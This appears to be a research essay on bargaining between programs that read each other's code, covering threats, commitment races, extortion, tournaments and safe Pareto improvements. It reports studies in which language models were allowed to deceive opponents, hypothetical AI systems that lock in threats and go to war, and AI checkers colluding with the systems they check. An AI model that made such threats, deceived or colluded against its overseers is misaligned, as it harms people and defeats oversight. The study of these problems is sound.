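PrudentBot and Grounded FairBot can fail to cooperate if their settings don't match. Suppose PrudentBot requires its opponent to defect against "always defect" at least 95% of the time, but Grounded FairBot has a 10% chance of cooperating unconditionally and so defects only 90% of the time. PrudentBot then defects, and Grounded FairBot usually copies it. In the running game, PrudentBot's owner averages 1.4 and Grounded FairBot's owner averages 0.9.

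If Grounded FairBot's random exit is rare enough to deter defection, no program can do better against any of the four than by cooperating. Every pairing with compatible settings is therefore also a program equilibrium, so an owner who expects one of these programs, but doesn't know which, can submit any of them.

This improves on matching texts, but all four programs aim for the same outcome. When FairBot meets the demanding program, both defect, even though both can analyse each other's code. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, distinguishes collective action problems, where the players agree on the outcome they would choose if they could coordinate, from bargaining problems. In a bargaining problem, each player may insist on a different efficient outcome, meaning one that nobody can improve on without making someone else worse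 off. Solving the collective action problem doesn't necessarily solve the bargaining problem.

In fight-or-relinquish, the players can do better than fighting each other only if one of them relinquishes. A rule such as "cooperate if the other program cooperates" doesn't determine which player relinquishes, or how often each does.

### Bargaining theory and the cost of punishing

Bargaining theory tries to settle such questions by picking one division of the gains. John Nash's solution starts from the disagreement point (*d*₁, *d*₂), the payoffs the players get if they fail to agree. It then selects the feasible payoffs (*u*₁, *u*₂) that maximise

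(*u*₁ − *d*₁)(*u*₂ − *d*₂),

the product of the two players' gains from agreeing. If disagreement in the running game means mutual defection, mutual cooperation gives a product of 2 × 2 = 4. The split of 4.2 and 1.2 gives only 3.2 × 0.2 = 0.64. Nash's solution is 3,3.

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, let the players choose the disagreement point themselves by making threats. Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, describe the game in two stages:

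1. Each player independently chooses a threat, which may be a mixed strategy. The two threats together determine the disagreement point.
2. The players receive the Nash bargaining solution for that disagreement point.

Each player therefore chooses the threat that leads to the best settlement for themselves, given the other's threat. Nash proved that this game has an equilibrium and that all its equilibria give the players the same payoffs.

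Now suppose that only Row can attack. If attacking leaves Row with −1 and Column with −3, as before, the threat gains Row nothing. If attacking leaves Row with 0.5, it improves Row's settlement:

| If the players disagree | Disagreement point | Settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| Row attacks and gets −1 | −1, −3 | 3, 3 |
| Row attacks and gets 0.5 | 0.5, −3 | 3.75, 1.875 |

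To see why, look at the efficient payoffs that give Row at least 3. They lie on the line 3*u*₁ + 2*u*₂ = 15, so each extra unit for Row costs Column 1.5. The product of the gains is largest on this line when

*u*₁ = 2.5 + *d*₁/2 − *d*₂/3.

Lowering Column's disagreement payoff by 1 raises Row's share by 1/3, but each unit that Row loses by attacking lowers it by 1/2. An attack that leaves Row with 0.5 gives Row 2.5 + 0.25 + 1 = 3.75. One that leaves Row with −1 gives 2.5 − 0.5 + 1 = 3, the same as Row would get without it. An attack that left Row with somewhat less than −1 would also lead to 3,3, because the line of efficient payoffs bends there. Row would do better to threaten defection only if attacking left it with less than −6. If both players could attack on the same terms, the settlement would return to 3,3.

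In Nash's theory, the value of a threat depends on how much it hurts the threatener compared with the target. The folk theorem doesn't make this distinction, and programs can enforce the payoffs 5 and 0 in both versions of the game.

Programs could easily carry out the settlement of 3.75 and 1.875. Row's program would cooperate with probability 5/8 and Column's would always cooperate. But the owners must first agree to use Nash's solution, and Nash's argument for it takes an extra step. In his 1953 game, the players make threats and then demands, and they carry out the threats if the demands are incompatible. The demand stage has many equilibria, because when two demands are just compatible, neither player gains by changing theirs.

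*Equilibrium and Infeasibility* (2026) explains how Nash chose among the equilibria. He used a series of games in which a smoothing function blurs the boundary between compatible and incompatible demands, and studied where the equilibria end up as the blur disappears. He gave no explicit example of such a function. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) offer what they consider a more solid foundation by developing another suggestion that Nash made but didn't pursue.

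Abreu and Pearce's 2007 paper derives Nash's settlement in a different way. Two players interact repeatedly and can sign an enforceable contract at any time. Without further assumptions, a folk theorem applies and almost any efficient division is possible. Abreu and Pearce add a small chance that each player is a stubborn type who follows a fixed bargaining strategy. Rational players imitate stubborn ones, and each waits for the other to concede.

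As the chance of meeting a genuinely stubborn type shrinks towards zero, a player can secure almost all of Nash's payoff by demanding it in every round while carrying out Nash's threat. In the version where attacking leaves Row with 0.5, Row would demand 3.75 and attack until Column accepted. This gives Nash's settlement some strategic support, but the argument depends on enforceable contracts and time to hold out. In a program game that the owners play once, neither owner can concede after a few damaging rounds.

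Owners could also use another bargaining theory, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each player the same fraction of their largest possible gain. If the disagreement point is 0.5 for Row and −3 for Column, Row could get a payoff of at most 5 and Column about 4.67. Each gets about 68% of that gain, so Row's payoff is about 3.54 and Column's is about 2.19.

It is also unclear which disagreement point to use. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) considers the Nash equilibrium of the underlying game and the outcome of Nash's threat game, and gives reason to doubt the first. In the example where the attacker loses little by attacking, this choice determines whether Row gets 3 or 3.75. Owners who share a bargaining theory and a disagreement point can use them to decide which programs to submit, but owners who disagree about either can submit incompatible programs.

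### The race to commit

An owner could try to avoid this problem by committing first and leaving the other to adapt. If Column knows that Row has irrevocably submitted the demanding program, Column does best to accept 1.2. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that this advantage can lead to a race in which both sides commit too soon.

An agent that chooses actions solely for their expected consequences makes a threat if it expects the other to give in, and gives in to a credible threat if refusing would be worse for it. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, because the other driver then has to swerve. If both throw away their steering wheels at once, they crash.

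According to Kokotajlo, which agent commits first depends on how much each has learned about the other's commitments before making its own, rather than on clock time. Simultaneous submission therefore doesn't end the race to commit first, because Row's owner can still decide to stop thinking about what Column might submit and settle on a fixed demand. Within the program game, the accommodating program acts as a late mover because it adapts to the demand it finds.

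Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve early on to resist bullies and punish them heavily. One counts it as bullying to demand more than Nash's solution allows, and the other sets the limit by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, they go to war. With the cheap attack, Row's system would insist on 3.75 for Row, and Column's would concede at most 3.54. Row would end up with 0.5 and Column with −3, over a difference of about 0.2 for Row and 0.3 for Column.

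Kokotajlo argues that even capable systems may not avoid this problem. The agents would benefit collectively from learning more before they commit, but each benefits individually from committing early, so they may commit before they are wise enough to choose well. AI systems might also find it easier than people do to commit, since changing their code could be enough. Kokotajlo isn't certain that the problem is serious and doesn't regard disaster as the default outcome.

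Delays in communication make incompatible demands more likely. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) describes two AI systems that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource. If verifying each other's commitments takes time, both may lock in the demand before either sees what the other has done.

Thinking less can even be an advantage, because a calculating negotiator may struggle to appear as stubborn as someone who really is. Schelling observes that a man who threatens to stab himself on someone's porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to be paid if his eyes are bloodshot.

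*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that an agent could avoid another agent's influence by not simulating it until after making its own commitment. Within days, the post's author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, and now claims only that the proposal might stop a small overlap between the two sides' demands from escalating into disaster.

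Conditional commitments prevent the crudest mistakes, such as failing to plan for an opponent who has already committed. But DiGiovanni argues that agents still have an incentive to limit how much their decisions depend on each other's, so their demands can clash.

### Refusing to reward threats

A threat is only worth making if its target might give in, so programs that never give in to threats could remove the reason to make them.

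Return to the original attack, which leaves Row with −1 and Column with −3. Row can submit "always defect" or a program that attacks unless Column cooperates. Column can submit a yielding program, which cooperates only if it finds Row's threat, or a refusing program, which always defects:

| | Column yields | Column refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Row threatens** | 5, 0 | −1, −3 |
| **Row makes no threat** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

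If Column yields with probability *y*, threatening earns Row 5*y* − (1 − *y*) = 6*y* − 1 on average. This is more than the 1 that Row gets without a threat only if *y* is greater than 1/3. Column can therefore remove Row's incentive to threaten by refusing with probability at least 2/3.

The same idea applies when Row makes a hard demand and threatens to defect if Column refuses. Suppose Row demands 4.2, while Column thinks Row should get 3. If Column accepts with probability 0.62, Row averages 0.62 × 4.2 + 0.38 × 1 = 2.98, slightly less than it would get by asking for 3. Column averages about 1.12, slightly more than it would get by always refusing.

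Row's demand has to be fixed before the draw. If Column's owner drew first and then submitted either an accepting or a refusing program, Row's program could read which one it faced. It could take 4.2 from the accepting program and settle for 3 with the refusing one, for an average of 3.74.

Refusal deters Row only if Row knows about it and responds to it. The table has two equilibria without an attack. In one, Row threatens because Column yields, and in the other, Column refuses and Row makes no threat. Column would therefore like to be known for always refusing, and Row for always carrying out threats. If both commit regardless of what the other does, they get −1 and −3.

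A program that refuses to give in to threats has to recognise them. *Extortion and trade negotiations* also defines extortion relative to a default, and points out that a threat alone doesn't make something extortion, because ordinary trade negotiations consist of repeated threats to walk away.

The demand for 4.2 can look like either one:

| Default | Column's change if it accepts 1.2 | Column's change if it refuses and gets 1 | Interpretation |
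|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual defection (1, 1) | +0.2 | 0 | A hard bargain |
| Mutual cooperation (3, 3) | −1.8 | −2 | Extortion |

Row's program and the payoffs are the same in both rows of the table. A program that rejects extortion and accepts trade needs to include a default, which the other program's source code doesn't supply.

Comparing the offer with the default isn't always enough either. The settlement of 3.75 and 1.875 looks like a gain from trade because it leaves Column better off than mutual defection would, but Column would have got 3 if Row had been unable to attack. To detect this, Column's program would have to work out what the parties would have agreed in that case.

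*Extortion and trade negotiations* suggests that it matters more for a default to be known than to be exactly right, because people can adjust to a known default. A shared convention could make refusal work well. Without one, a program that rejects any offer below 3 as extortion is in effect demanding 3, and this will conflict with a program whose author considers 3.75 fair.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* also finds that extortion and bargaining have the same basic payoff structure, but says they differ in other ways. For example, a threat shows everyone else that the threatener is willing to be uncooperative, which can lose it future trade. A one-shot game leaves out this effect.

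### Bargaining without an expected equilibrium

All the approaches so far try to predict or influence which equilibrium the players will reach, but the players may not reach one. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, June 2026) models bargaining without assuming that they will.

Two AI agents, Alice and Bob, both want a resource, such as computing power or a legal settlement. Before they bargain, each can take any of these steps at any time:

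- **Commit to a constraint** on the program it will eventually use. It might resolve never to accept less than half, or hand its remaining decisions to a successor.
- **Open or close an information channel**, such as a trusted server that reports the other agent's commitments.
- **Prepare**, by thinking more or by developing new ways to make commitments.

Each agent commits to a single program, and bargaining begins once each knows the other's program. Each program then outputs a demand and a fallback plan in case bargaining fails. If the demands are compatible, the agents divide the resource accordingly. Otherwise, each agent carries out its fallback plan, which may be to walk away or to fight.

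DiGiovanni's example is a program that demands everything if it can prove that the other program would eventually accept this. Otherwise, it insists on at least half and fights if they disagree. Two copies of it can share the resource equally, because neither would accept nothing. It takes everything from a program that always gives in and fights one that insists on 70%.

The model builds on Tennenholtz's program games but drops several of their assumptions. Agents can commit at different times and in stages, their abilities can change, and they may be unable to read each other's source code. They also don't have to maximise expected payoffs or follow any particular decision theory. For simplicity, DiGiovanni still assumes that there are only two agents, that every commitment is fully credible, and that neither agent has private information that might itself cause a conflict.

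With so many ways to make conditional commitments, the agents might be expected to find compatible demands. DiGiovanni, in *Taboo "equilibrium"* (2026), considers three ways they could try to guarantee this:

1. **Bob looks first.** Bob could read Alice's program on the server before choosing his own. But Alice could include a clause that demands more if he looked, since looking suggests that he is likely to give in.
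2. **Bob's program adapts.** Bob could choose without looking but submit a program that lowers its demand if the two demands turn out to be incompatible. Alice could then include a clause that demands more from adaptable programs.
3. **Both reason alike.** If Alice and Bob make decisions in sufficiently similar ways, each might treat a fair choice of their own as evidence that the other will choose fairly too. But agents with the same decision theory may still model the situation differently or pay attention to different evidence.

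The second problem also arises in the running game. Suppose Row submits this selective program:

*If Column's text is that of the accommodating program, follow the demanding program's rule. Otherwise, follow FairBot's rule.*

| | Column: FairBot | Column: accommodating program |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: demanding program** | 1, 1 | 4.2, 1.2 |
| **Row: selective program** | 3, 3 | 4.2, 1.2 |

Column gains 0.2 by being accommodating if Row submits the demanding program, but loses 1.8 if Row submits the selective one. Column should therefore submit FairBot if it thinks the selective program is more than one ninth as likely as the demanding one. That could be a reasonable choice, but both owners get 1 if Row has submitted the demanding program.

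A harsher punishment makes submitting FairBot riskier for Column. If Row's demanding program attacks when its search fails, FairBot gets Column −3 instead of 1.2 against it. Column should then submit FairBot only if it thinks the selective program is at least 2.3 times as likely as the demanding one.

Row has a similar dilemma. The selective program does at least as well as the demanding one against each of Column's programs in the table. But Column might submit a program that accommodates only the demanding program's text and otherwise follows FairBot's rule. Row would then get 4.2 with the demanding program and 3 with the selective one. Each owner's best choice depends on what kinds of flexibility they expect from the other, and the payoffs alone don't determine those expectations.

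DiGiovanni thinks predicting a Nash equilibrium assumes too much, because an agent that learns enough about its opponent to reach an equilibrium may end up in one that is worse for it. Agents therefore have a reason to commit while still uncertain.

DiGiovanni argues that past behaviour may be a poor guide to what rational agents will do, because earlier interactions may have had lower stakes or taken place under different conditions, and the agents may have changed their minds since. Agents also cannot rely on introspection to predict each other, because rational agents may reason in many different ways. An agent might accurately predict those that reason as it does, but not others.

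DiGiovanni quotes economists in support, including Pearce, whose later work with Abreu favours Nash's settlement. Pearce argued in 1984 that a player can work out the other's strategy by imagining being in their position only if there is a single rational choice. If there are several, the players' expectations may not match.

DiGiovanni proposes studying what agents might plausibly believe about each other and what each would do given those beliefs. This approach can explain how a conflict might arise, but it is much less precise than bargaining theory. Many outcomes remain possible unless something narrows down the agents' beliefs, and DiGiovanni expects only rough conclusions at this stage.

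The argument also doesn't imply that conflict is inevitable, and DiGiovanni wrote in 2023 that smart agents would probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall. The objection to adaptable programs doesn't apply to a program that renegotiates only when the other side hasn't raised its demands in response, because that program gives Alice no reason to demand more.

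## Testing what happens when programs are written, trained or selected

Theory does not settle which programs owners will submit. Evidence on this comes from tournaments between programs that people wrote, and from experiments in which language models write the programs, successful programs spread through a population, or agents learn by adjusting numerical parameters.

### Tournaments

In 2013, members of the forum LessWrong entered 21 programs in a tournament where each pair played the Prisoner's Dilemma once. Each program received its opponent's source code. The announcement, *Prisoner's Dilemma (with visible source code) Tournament*, included a sample entry that ran its opponent against a program that always cooperates, and cooperated if the opponent cooperated in that run.

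*Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (Mennen, 2013) reports that the top three programs ignored their opponents' code and chose their moves at random. The winner defected about 80% of the time. Luck mattered a great deal, though, since three programs that always cooperated scored 24, 26 and 28.

When a reader reran the tournament 100 times, the winner dropped to third on average, and a program by an entrant called Quinn came first. It cooperated with the plainest unconditional cooperators. Against everyone else, it waited nine seconds and then defected. An opponent that simulated it more than once could exceed the time limit and get 0, instead of the 1 it would get from mutual defection. The time limit had accidentally let a program lower an opponent's score without lowering its own. Quinn expected these opponents to defect anyway and just wanted to lower their scores, so the delay wasn't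 meant as a threat.

A later tournament ran on the prediction market site Manifold. Its rules, given in *Which <=240 character program wins the iterated prisoner's dilemma?*, limited each JavaScript program to 240 characters. Programs could read their opponent's code, run it and see the history of the match, which lasted between 1 and 100 rounds. In each round, each program's payoff was 2 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, its payoff was 3 and the other's was 0. A program's score was the sum of its average payoffs in 42 matches, including one against itself.

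| Program | Score |
|---|---|
| Winner, by an entrant called Multicore | 85 |
| Runner-up | 80 |
| Tit for tat | 66 |
| Average of all programs | 59.5 |
| Always defect | 57 |
| Always cooperate | 42 |

The winner ran its opponent to predict the opponent's move in the current round, and its moves in the next two rounds if the winner defected twice. If the opponent would cooperate now and then punish both defections, the winner played tit for tat. Otherwise, it defected. Like PrudentBot, it cooperated with programs that would punish it and exploited unconditional cooperators. Multicore wrote a new simulator instead of using the one provided, so that opponents designed to detect simulation would not notice it.

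The scores give a rough idea of how often programs punished defection. "Always cooperate" gets 2 when its opponent cooperates and 0 otherwise, so a score of 42 means that its opponents cooperated in about half of all rounds, after weighting each match equally. By the same calculation, opponents of "always defect" cooperated in about 18% of rounds. Programs therefore cooperated much less with "always defect", but it still scored no worse than "always cooperate".

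Filan, whose own program came third, recalled that many entrants checked for text that signalled cooperation. One public entry cooperated if the opponent's code contained `r = 1`, the instruction to cooperate, though a program can contain this text and still defect. The 240-character limit left little room for anything better, and running an opponent's code was risky because a program that took more than a second was disqualified from the whole tournament. Filan thought simple text checks were better than nothing under these conditions.

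Multicore's simulator finished ahead of three programs with responses prepared for particular opponents, which were followed by one that analysed its opponent's code. In the LessWrong tournament, the last-placed program searched its opponent's code for words such as "quine" and "eval". It would have cooperated with a plain defector because the defector's code contained none of those words.

Some programs in the Manifold tournament accepted exploitation without being threatened. They cooperated only with particular opponents, which raised those opponents' scores. Entrants could bet on the result, so they could profit by helping a promising program and betting on it. Multicore's program had four such helpers, but Multicore calculated that the top five would have finished in the same order without any helpers. Neither tournament's published results describe a program that demanded an unequal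 split and punished refusal, although the Manifold rules would have allowed one.

### Language models as authors

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether language models could understand programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They took 239 programs from a public library and asked the models whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against a program that always cooperates. To make the models follow the logic instead of relying on names, they also tested versions with the comments removed and every variable and function renamed.

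| Model | Original code | Renamed code |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 84.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 86.7% | 83.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 83.4% |
| Mistral Small | 79.7% | 73.9% |

These scores are the percentages of correct answers from Kimi K2, GPT-4.1 and Mistral Small when asked to reason step by step. Without this instruction, Mistral Small scored only 40.2% on the original code. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these figures probably understate what current models can do.

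The test doesn't measure whether a model can identify threats. The opponent always cooperates, so a program never has a reason to punish it. Tit for tat and "always cooperate" therefore have the same correct answer, and a model could score perfectly without identifying that tit for tat punishes defection.

In the next experiment, Kimi K2 wrote programs for both players over ten stages. After each stage, it wrote each player a new program based on the opponent's previous program and the results. The two programs then played ten rounds, during which they could read each other's current code. The base games were the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with the running game's payoffs, and the Coin Game, in which players collect coins on a small grid. A player gets 1 for any coin, but if the coin is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses 2.

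Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave the model one of three objectives: maximise its payoff, do so as cooperatively as possible, or do so with permission to deceive. They ran each pairing ten times and used GPT-4o to classify the programs:

- **Cooperative agents** mostly wrote defences against the opponent's previous program and rarely tried to exploit it.
- **Deceptive agents** made the most attempts at exploitation and were the only ones to use feints at all often.
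- **Payoff-maximising agents** mixed defence and exploitation.

After the first stage, only 9.9% of the responses showed no clear reaction to the opponent's previous program. Because the researchers assigned the objectives, these results don't show how often a model would choose to deceive without being told that it could.

All three types generally did best against cooperative agents. Exploitation was moderate, however, and deceptive agents did not substantially outperform their opponents. One deceptive agent in the Coin Game planned to predict its opponent's next move and hide the prediction behind a decoy function. The finished program predicted the moves and used vague function names, but it had no decoy function.

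The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they became simpler and moved towards variants of tit for tat. These variants punish in later rounds, as players can in any repeated game, so the study is weaker evidence about punishment that depends on reading source code. It does not report how often programs carried out a punishment, and it did not test extortion. GPT-4o's categories did not include a demand backed by a threat.

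A smaller experiment tested something closer to the exact-match program. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the two programs in each pair independently, with instructions to cooperate with similar code. Over ten matches of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. This suggests that language models can write programs that cooperate despite small differences in their code, such as an extra space, at least when both follow the same instructions. However, the instructions also suggested starting cooperatively and using tit for tat as a fallback, and no program was designed to exploit the other.

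### Which programs spread

A program's success depends on which other programs are common. Replicator dynamics models this with a large population whose members are matched at random, each using one program from a fixed list. If *x* is a program's share of the population, then

rate of change of *x* = *x* × (the program's average payoff − the population's average payoff).

Suppose half the population in the running game uses DUPOC and half uses "always defect". DUPOC averages (3 + 1)/2 = 2 and "always defect" gets 1, so DUPOC spreads. If "always cooperate" is also present, the two do equally well once the defectors are gone. But if unconditional cooperators make up more than half the population, "always defect" averages more than 3 and can return.

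Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used this model to see which of their three types of agent would survive. In the Coin Game, payoff-maximising agents took over whatever the starting mix. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable. They call these outcomes approximate program equilibria, but they tested them only against the other two types, so a new program could still do better.

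Duclaux and colleagues applied the model to eight programs whose actions against each other were known. The programs were DUPOC, CUPOD, "always cooperate", "always defect" and four from the LessWrong tournament, including its sample entry. Each program received 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. If only one defected, it received 3 and the cooperator received −1.

Mutual defection was still an equilibrium, as was a mixture in which both players cooperated 11/18 of the time. But all 1,000 randomly chosen starting populations ended in full cooperation. DUPOC survived in all of them, usually alongside "always cooperate" and the sample entry.

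Punishment was essential to this result. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player used DUPOC with probability at least 1/9. The other two surviving programs can be exploited, and they depend on DUPOC to make that unprofitable. DUPOC carried out its threat against defectors while any remained, but no longer needed to once all the other programs were cooperating.

The result held up fairly well when the list of programs changed. Adding two programs, one of which defected only against DUPOC, reduced the share of populations that reached full cooperation to 97.5%. Duclaux and colleagues also had to make an assumption about two matches whose outcomes depend on unsolved questions about proof length. Under the opposite assumption, 95.9% of populations reached full cooperation.

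Extortion could not emerge because every program either cooperated or defected with certainty, and none demanded an unequal split. Such a program can spread in the running game. Suppose the list contains only FairBot, the demanding program and the accommodating program. While the demanding program is rare, the other two get about 3 each. The demanding program gets 4.2 against accommodating programs and 1 against FairBots, so it spreads if accommodating programs make up more than 62.5% of the population.

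The population then settles at six demanding programs for every accommodating one. In about 73% of matches, two demanding programs meet and both carry out their threats. The average payoff is only 1.46. Selection can therefore lead to frequent punishment if the list includes a program that makes unequal demands.

### How much programs know about each other

Duclaux and colleagues then withheld the opponent's code and gave each program only the probabilities that it was facing each of the eight programs. A program cooperated if the probabilities of the opponents it would cooperate with added up to at least a set level, which the paper calls caution. With a caution of 0.8, for example, a program cooperated only if there was at least an 80% chance that it was facing such an opponent.

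They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removed. At 0, the information revealed nothing about the opponent, and at 1, it identified the opponent exactly. In one version of the experiment, programs were hard to tell apart if they behaved alike, and in the other, if they had similar code.

Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency increased. With a caution of 0.8 in the first version, every population ended in mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, and every population reached full cooperation at 0.48. More cautious programs needed more information:

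| Caution | Transparency needed when similar behaviour causes confusion | Transparency needed when similar code causes confusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Below these levels, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges in the first version, where they kept cycling and both players cooperated about 20% of the time. Mutual defection was still an equilibrium above these levels, but no population simulated there ended in it.

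The pattern makes sense because a threat can only deter a deviation that the other program can detect. The exact thresholds should not be taken too seriously, since they depend on eight simple programs. Under the opposite assumption about the unsolved matches, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but each level of caution no longer had a single threshold.

The paper is motivated by concern about AI systems that are supposed to check each other's work. Cooperation between these systems would be collusion, and limiting what they know about each other might help prevent it.

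### Trained agents

Most modern AI systems learn by adjusting large sets of numbers, known as parameters, rather than by rewriting source code. Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, model this by having each player choose a number instead of a program. If Row chooses θ₁ and Column chooses θ₂, Row cooperates with probability

*p* = σ(θ₁ + γθ₂),

and Column's probability *q* is the same with the two numbers swapped. The function σ turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 1/2. The coupling γ determines how strongly each player's behaviour responds to the other's number. If γ is 0, the players ignore each other.

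Each player repeatedly adjusts their number in whichever direction raises their own payoff. Suppose both numbers start near 0 in the running game, so that each player cooperates about half the time. Row's payoff is 1 − *p* + 4*q* − *pq*. Here, a small increase in *p* lowers Row's payoff by 1.5 times the increase, and a small increase in *q* raises it by 3.5 times the increase. Raising θ₁ slightly raises *q* by γ times as much as it raises *p*. Row therefore gains by becoming more cooperative if 3.5γ > 1.5, or γ > 3/7. In simulations, learning switched from defection to cooperation when γ was close to 3/7.

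Learning to cooperate doesn't guarantee an equilibrium. Todorov and colleagues limit the numbers to between −5 and 5 and check whether a player could gain by moving away from 5 while the other stayed there. With γ = 1.5, neither could, so near-certain cooperation is an equilibrium. With γ = 0.7, it isn't, because Column's response is too weak to deter Row from switching to −5. After the switch, Row cooperates only 18% of the time while Column still cooperates 82% of the time, and Row gets about 3.94 instead of 3. With γ = 1.5, the same switch would reduce Column's cooperation to 8% and Row's payoff to about 0.3.

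In the fixed version of these experiments, the researchers built the punishment into the rule. In the learned version, agents used a small neural network to learn how strongly to respond. Agents that started with a strong response reached high total payoffs, but those that started with none did not reliably learn one. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite an earlier study in which learning agents that could see each other's inner workings also failed to reach cooperative equilibria. The study by Todorov and colleagues did not test extortion. Both players respond equally strongly in the fixed version, and the results for the learned version give only total payoffs, not each player's share.

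*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach and replaces the neural network's parameters, which are too hard for another agent to interpret, with source code. A language model reads the opponent's program and writes the best response it can find, then improves it using the payoffs and tests of whether the code runs properly. The players can repeat this process, each responding to the other's latest program.

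Lin and colleagues report that the method solves several coordination games and a task in which agents gather food together. Players in such games already benefit from coordinating, so this success provides little evidence about punishment or extortion.

In the running game, the result would depend heavily on the first program. Both players would end up defecting if the first program were "always cooperate", but cooperating if it were an exact-match program for mutual cooperation. If Row started with the demanding program, Column would give in.

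## Limiting the loss when threats collide

When two owners submit incompatible demands and both programs punish by attacking, each owner gets −4. The programs could avoid much of this loss without deciding whose demand was fair, as long as both allowed for a less harmful outcome when demands conflict.

Such an arrangement is a safe Pareto improvement. Suppose a change replaces each player's program *p*ᵢ with a new program *f*ᵢ(*p*ᵢ), and let *U*ᵢ be player *i*'s payoff. The change is a safe Pareto improvement if

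*U*ᵢ(*f*₁(*p*₁), *f*₂(*p*₂)) ≥ *U*ᵢ(*p*₁, *p*₂) for every player *i* and every pair of original programs,

and if at least one player gets strictly more for at least one pair. The condition has to hold for every pair of programs the owners might have submitted. An agreement always to play 3,3 fails this test, because Row might otherwise have got 4.2.

### A changed game for delegates

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, introduced the idea with two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each appoints a delegate to decide whether to demand the desert, and whether to raise an army:

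| | Armed demand | Armed restraint | Unarmed demand | Unarmed restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Armed demand** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Armed restraint** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Unarmed demand** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Unarmed restraint** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Being armed is better whatever the other side does, so both delegates raise armies. If both then demand the desert, the countries go to war and each gets −3.

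The countries can instead tell their delegates to choose only between the two unarmed options, and to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were worth −3 to each side. To the delegates, this game looks the same as the armed one, so they clash if they would have clashed there, but each country then gets 1 instead of −3. The other outcomes give the same payoffs as before.

The pretence is necessary because demanding would always be better than restraint if the delegates used the true payoff of 1 for a clash. Both would then demand, and each country would get 1. That is worse for a country that would otherwise have won the desert and got 2.

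Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that delegates never choose an option if another is better whatever the other side does, and that removing the worse option doesn't affect their choices. They also assume that delegates play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the payoffs. The countries don't have to predict whether the delegates will clash, or agree on how likely a clash is.

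A threat enforces the arrangement. Each country's program uses the changed game if the other's program is analogous. Otherwise it makes an armed demand, which limits the other country's payoff to 0. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that any safe Pareto improvement can be made a program equilibrium in this way if the default gives each player at least their punishment level.

### Surrogate goals

Sometimes one player alone can bring about a safe Pareto improvement. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, two robots share a resource and each choose between two projects. Robot 1 can steal the resource or use it properly, and Robot 2 can guard it or allow free access. By default, Robot 1 steals and Robot 2 guards.

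Robot 1's owner forbids stealing, but tells the robot to value each outcome as it would have valued the matching outcome with theft. Robot 2 sees this and stops guarding, although its own goals haven't changed. The robots should then choose projects as before, and both owners gain in every case:

| Projects (Robot 1, Robot 2) | Theft and guarding | Proper use and free access |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 2, 4 | 3, 5 |
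| 1, 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 2 |
| 2, 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| 2, 2 | 4, 2 | 5, 3 |

Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that an owner with this power may not be able to collect 5 by simply committing Robot 1 to Project 2, because the other side may already be committed to resisting such tricks or may want a reputation for resisting them.

A surrogate goal applies the one-sided method to threats. A player gives its agent a new goal, such as preserving a worthless file, and makes the agent care slightly more about it than about the harm others might threaten. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work by Oesterheld in 2016, and the name to a 2017 blog post by Tobias Baumann.

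Suppose deleting Column's file would reduce Row's payoff by the same amount as attacking. Column's program treats the deletion as slightly worse than an attack, so threatening to delete the file works at least as well, and Row has no reason to threaten an attack instead. If Column's program refuses and Row carries out the threat, Column's owner loses a worthless file instead of suffering an attack.

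This works only if Column's program gives in to both kinds of threat about equally often. If it ignored threats to the file, Row would go back to threatening attacks. If it gave in to threats to the file much more readily than to threats of attack, Row could extract more from Column than before.

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, surrogate goals arguably only work if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. An agent that sets its demands first, knowing that later threats will target something it considers worthless, has less reason for restraint than one that already has the surrogate goal and could lose something it values.

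### Programs that renegotiate

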